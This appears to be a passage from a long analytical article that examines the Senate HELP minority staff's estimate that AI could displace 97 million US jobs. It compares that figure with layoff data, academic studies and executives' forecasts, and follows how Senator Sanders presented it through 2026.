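| Acemoglu, in Goldman Sachs | Net loss | US jobs | Five years | Below 2 to 4% |
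| Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff | Displacement | US jobs | Ten years | 58% |

### Layoffs and hiring since the report

The staff's estimate of 97 million lost jobs over ten years averages about 800,000 a month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the figure for October 2026 alone at around 1,200.

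At the staff's average pace, more than 11 million people would have lost their jobs between the report's release and early December 2026. Many might have found new jobs, but a shock of that size should be visible in the national figures. HRD America (December 2026) reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November, although employers had cut 6,000 jobs.

The layoff count is a crude measure. It covers announced cuts (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026), and the bank has not shown how it counts them, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. The count may be too high if companies are using AI as an excuse, as Song and Scherer suspect. It may also be too low, because it leaves out posts that employers never filled and jobs lost to robots and other machinery, which the staff included in their forecast.

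Briggs's June estimate covers the unfilled posts because he looked at job growth instead of layoffs. He thought AI was reducing that growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month across fields such as technology, management consulting and graphic design. Even the higher number is less than 2% of the average monthly pace implied by the staff's figure.

Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs. That is more than the number of layoffs blamed on AI, but an unemployed graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and the work lasts only as long as the building boom.

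Economists have also looked for wider effects. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab and a Brookings researcher published a study of how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. According to a 2026 review of the evidence for Brookings, the pace was similar to the pace after 1984 and 1996, when computers and then the internet came into commercial use, and it had not sped up since ChatGPT's release. But this kind of comparison can miss a problem confined to one age group.

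Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found such a problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study of payroll records from the company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers showed little difference. According to Faisal, the Stanford group's August 2026 study puts the shortfall for young workers at about 19%.

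Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. The Brookings review cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in a government survey that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations. That doesn't contradict the Stanford result, since the survey is too small to study narrow age groups in the same detail. The timing is a stronger objection. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and that rising interest rates fit the dates better. Frank and colleagues found much the same. AI may have made an existing slump worse for young workers, but it can't account for all of the 19%.

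The signs became clearer during 2026. Wilkins writes that in August Goldman's analysts could see AI's effect on hiring in employment data, but only in a narrow set of industries. By late October, a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that people who lost their jobs were taking about five weeks longer to find new ones, and that workers aged 35 and over were suffering most.

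### Could the losses come later?

None of this refutes the staff's forecast, because they never said the losses would be spread evenly over the decade. Suppose displacement doubles every year and reaches 97 million in total after ten years. The first year then accounts for only about 95,000 jobs, which is not far from what Briggs thinks is happening, but the last year accounts for more than 48 million, or 29% of all jobs in 2023. If displacement grows by 50% a year instead, the first year's losses are about 860,000, well above anything in the data so far. The staff's total is therefore still arithmetically possible, but only with an extraordinary acceleration towards the end.

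Recessions are one reason to expect some acceleration. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. Companies tend to automate when they need to cut costs. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expected the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year. So a quiet period of growth is weak evidence about the whole decade. But Briggs already knew about this pattern when he put displacement at 9%.

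AI has improved much since the staff used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, to rate tasks. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, ARC Prize. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A current model might well rate the tasks of accountants and software developers as more automatable than GPT-4.1 did.

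Yet the measured effect on employment remains small. Neil Thompson of MIT, another guest on the Goldman Sachs podcast, explained that a system that can do a task in principle still needs the right information, such as a patient's private medical records, and must be cheap enough to be worth running. He expects businesses to adopt AI much more slowly than its capabilities grow, with large businesses automating before small ones. The small effect so far could mean that heavy job losses are still to come, or that employers will never automate many of the tasks that AI can do.

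The advances since 2025 on tests of reasoning and programming are also relevant to the staff's forecast for accountants, but much less so to the forecasts for fast food workers and shelf stockers. Those two forecasts depend on robotics and together account for about 5.5 million of the projected job losses.

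## How did Sanders and the staff defend the findings?

The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff defended the estimate in advance, in a paragraph that appears both in the executive summary and after the results. "The reality is no one knows exactly what will happen," they wrote, citing "tremendous uncertainty" about what AI can really do, how it will affect the rest of the economy, and how governments and markets will respond. They said their "basic analysis" had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and showed "one potential future" in which corporations push hard to replace workers.

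On this reading, the figure of 97 million lost jobs is a scenario to which the staff assigned no probability. That fairly answers the charge that they claimed certainty, but the caveats address only some of the critics' objections. The staff conceded that ChatGPT has limitations without naming any, and they said nothing about their own inference from task ratings to job losses.

### What the public heard on 6 October

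Few of these caveats reached the public. The only one in the report's title is the word "could". Sanders' office kept "could" in its press release, attributed the job-loss percentages to a "ChatGPT-based model" and said the threat was a choice, not inevitable. The office left out the uncertainty about AI's capabilities and the limitations of ChatGPT.

Sanders left out more of the caveats in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, an op-ed that Fox News published the same day. He acknowledged "strong disagreements" about AI's effects but didn't mention ChatGPT. He introduced his account of the coming decade with "unless we act, here is what's likely to happen", a much stronger claim than "one potential future".

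He also suggested that the estimate was too low. Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders warns AI could replace 100 million jobs, proposes robot tax* (2025), which summarizes a television clip from that day, mentions the suggestion without quoting him. In the op-ed he wrote, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate".

This doesn't fit well with the "up to 97 million" in the press release or with the staff's scenario, which already assumes aggressive employers. The estimate could still be too low if machines turn out to be more capable than GPT-4.1 predicted. Sanders seems to have had this in mind, because he went straight on to forecasts by Jim Farley, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

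### The executives' forecasts

The staff quoted those three men and Dario Amodei. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a speech to the Senate on 25 February, Sanders added Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years from May 2025 |
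| Jim Farley, Ford | AI could eliminate half of US white-collar jobs | Ten years from June 2025 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | "Probably none of us will have a job" | None given |
| Bill Gates, Microsoft co-founder | Humans "won't be needed for most things" | Ten years from 2025 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar work | 12 to 18 months from February 2026 |

Farley expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear, while the staff's table has accountants losing 64% of their jobs, software developers 54% and most secretaries and administrative assistants 80%. If he is right, the staff's estimates for those occupations are too high, so his forecast gives no reason to think the staff's number is too low.

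Amodei's forecast is also milder than the staff's. Unemployment of 20% would mean roughly 34 million people out of work, about a third of the 97 million jobs in the staff's estimate. Both could be right, since people who lose a job and find another are no longer unemployed, but his forecast doesn't show that the larger number is correct.

Musk and Gates did go further than the staff, but Musk gave no date in the remark the staff quoted, so it is weak evidence about the next ten years. In the op-ed, Sanders asked what would happen to "tens of millions of Americans" if Musk and Gates were "only half right". Half of all American jobs is about 84 million, so this assumption is less cautious than it sounds, and he offered no evidence for it.

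Sanders was more careful in the Senate. He said the industry's leaders were "perhaps" exaggerating or wrong about some details, but that people should listen to them anyway. That is a sensible argument for preparing, because these people decide what their companies build. He also quoted OpenAI's charter, which describes the company's goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter is good evidence of OpenAI's aim, but not of how soon it will succeed or how many employers will adopt its systems. Suleyman's 18-month forecast will be the first that anyone can check, in August 2027.

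### What companies said about their own staff

The press release names Amazon, Walmart, UnitedHealth Group and JPMorgan Chase among companies "openly telling investors that AI will allow them to slash payrolls". The quotations in the staff's table support this only for JPMorgan. Amazon's statement came from a message to employees. Walmart told investors that it had automated more than half of its fulfilment-centre volume, which lowered the cost of each delivery, but the quoted passage doesn't mention payrolls. Walmart's chief executive said AI would change "literally every job", which doesn't necessarily mean eliminating jobs.

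The UnitedHealth quotation in the executive summary is misleading. The staff wrote that the company expected "AI will direct over half of our calls" in 2025, but in their table the sentence continues "to the best resource". So UnitedHealth was describing software that routes calls, which a person might still answer.

JPMorgan's statement is the most useful in the table, partly because it includes business growth, which the staff left out of their calculation. Marianne Lake, an executive at the bank, expected operations headcount to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. With growth of 25%, each unit of business would need 28% fewer staff (0.9 ÷ 1.25 = 0.72).

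If both trends continued for another five years, each unit of business would need 48% fewer workers than at the start, which is close to the 58% of jobs that the staff expect the whole economy to lose. But headcount would fall by only 19%, because growth would offset most of the saving. Lake described the operations team as "at the tip of the spear" in using AI, so the rest of the bank would presumably change more slowly.

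United Parcel Service (UPS) reported that, with more technology and automation, it had delivered the same volume in the last quarter of 2024 as a year earlier using three million fewer hours of work, equivalent to about 5,800 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. This shows that automation can reduce the need for labour in a large business, although UPS didn't separate AI from other changes. The quotations from Meta and Microsoft are about investment and progress in AI, not staffing.

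The staff also cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 40% of companies planned to reduce their workforce because of AI. That figure is a share of companies rather than jobs, so a firm that plans to cut ten jobs counts as much as one that plans to cut ten thousand.

Finally, they quoted companies that sell automation. Artisan, a start-up, advertised with the slogan "stop hiring humans", and the self-driving truck company Aurora told investors that it could reduce customers' driver costs by about 24 to 40%. These quotations show that companies market automation partly as a way to save labour. Aurora's figure is also relevant to the objection that the staff ignored the price of automation. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, a Fox News op-ed from spring 2026, Sanders asked why any business would hire a person when AI and robotics could cut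 its labour costs by 80 to 90%. He gave no source for those numbers. Even Aurora, which had an incentive to make its product sound attractive, claimed at most half that saving.

### Research on earlier automation

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's research is stronger evidence than any of these statements, but it supports a different claim. They attribute 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to a fall in the relative pay of groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly.

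This supports the staff's argument that automation can leave many workers worse off, including some who keep a job. It is therefore relevant to proposals such as profit-sharing and stronger unions. But a study of relative wages can't show how many jobs AI will replace by 2035, and Acemoglu's own forecast for AI is far below the staff's.

Two other estimates in the report look closer to the staff's result, but they measure exposure to AI rather than job losses. McKinsey wrote that AI technologies had the potential to automate activities that take up 60 to 70% of employees' time, and the United Nations estimated that up to a third of jobs in advanced countries were at risk.

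### Where the 97 million figure went

Three days after the release, the HELP Committee held a hearing on AI. According to MeriTalk (2025), Sanders said that earlier technological revolutions had often produced more jobs in the end, but that "many people who know more about this" doubted it would happen this time. For this argument he relied on other people's judgment rather than his staff's calculation.

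Two witnesses gave Sanders better support. Carlos Aramayo, who leads a hotel and hospitality workers' union in Boston, described hotels replacing front-desk staff and phone operators with machines, and a baseball stadium replacing beer sellers with grab-and-go technology. His testimony is the kind critics found missing from the report, although it covers only a few occupations. Juliet Schor, a professor at Boston College, said nobody can know AI's exact effect on jobs but regulation was worth starting anyway. Her argument doesn't depend on the 97 million figure or any other. She also recommended studying how many layoffs AI really causes, since companies may use it as a socially acceptable excuse.

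Sanders kept using his staff's figure for several months. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, a Guardian op-ed from late 2025, he repeated "nearly 100m jobs" and the percentages for five occupations without mentioning ChatGPT or the staff's caveats. But he listed AI's effect on the economy and working people among the "outstanding questions" that he and his staff would answer in a further report. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in a television interview on 28 December, he cited Musk and Gates when he asked how people without jobs would pay the rent.

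In his February Senate speech, Sanders called the staff's work a "well-researched report" and again said that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs. He didn't tell the Senate that the number came from a language model's ratings. Accounts of a talk he gave at Stanford University differ. The Guardian's *‘Slow this thing down’* says he cited projections of tens of millions of lost jobs, while People's World's *U.S. faces fast loss of 100 million jobs to Artificial Intelligence* gives the higher figure.

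On 23 March, a month after the Senate speech, Sanders (2026) wrote to the committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, asking for a hearing with Jeff Bezos about plans to automate factories. Without mentioning his staff's report, he cited Cognizant, an information technology consultancy, which he said had estimated that AI could disrupt 93% of American jobs to some degree and eliminate 30%.

Thirty per cent of American jobs is about 50 million, or roughly half the staff's total. Sanders gave no period for Cognizant's estimate, so the two figures may not be comparable, and he didn't explain how they fit together. He noted that the 30% was 15 percentage points higher than Cognizant's estimate three years earlier. The estimate had therefore doubled, which suggests that it could change a lot again.

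After that, Sanders mostly spoke of "millions" or "tens of millions". In a spring 2026 Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he wrote that AI "could displace tens of millions of workers". Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* quotes him asking at a press conference with union leaders how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan.

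In September, NPR broadcast an interview with Sanders about the risks of AI, Fadel's *Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call'* (2026). Its summary gives no job figure. Six days later, he spoke at Riverside Church in New York and agreed with the UN secretary-general that runaway AI is an existential threat, according to the text The Nation published as *People Are Sick and Tired of the Status Quo. People Want Change* (2026). The headline of Puri's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could 'Eliminate Tens of Millions of Jobs'* (2026) gives the job figure he used in the speech.

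The change to "tens of millions" does not amount to a retraction. The Fox News op-ed of 6 October had already used that phrase beside the figure of nearly 100 million, and the phrase also covers 97 million. Sanders gave no reason for the change in his letter or in the op-eds that followed.

Sanders didn't soften his warnings either. In the spring Fox News op-ed, he told readers there was "a good chance" AI would take their jobs. TechRadar quoted him as saying that in ten years "the idea of a manufacturing job will no longer exist". His staff estimated a 61% loss for team assemblers, the only factory occupation among their twenty largest losses.

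Some of his evidence did improve. In the February speech and the spring Fox News op-ed, he cited the Stanford payroll study of young workers. He correctly told the Senate that the study had found a 16% "relative decline" in employment in jobs exposed to AI. In the op-ed he left out "relative", so readers could easily think that 16% of those jobs had disappeared.

Neither Sanders nor a spokesperson appears to have publicly answered the criticisms of the method. Fore wrote the day after the release that Fortune had asked Sanders for further comment, but the article contains no reply. Politicians often ignore think-tank articles and podcasts, so his silence doesn't mean he accepts the objections. The staff's paragraph of caveats still seems to be the fullest defence of the calculation that they or Sanders have given.
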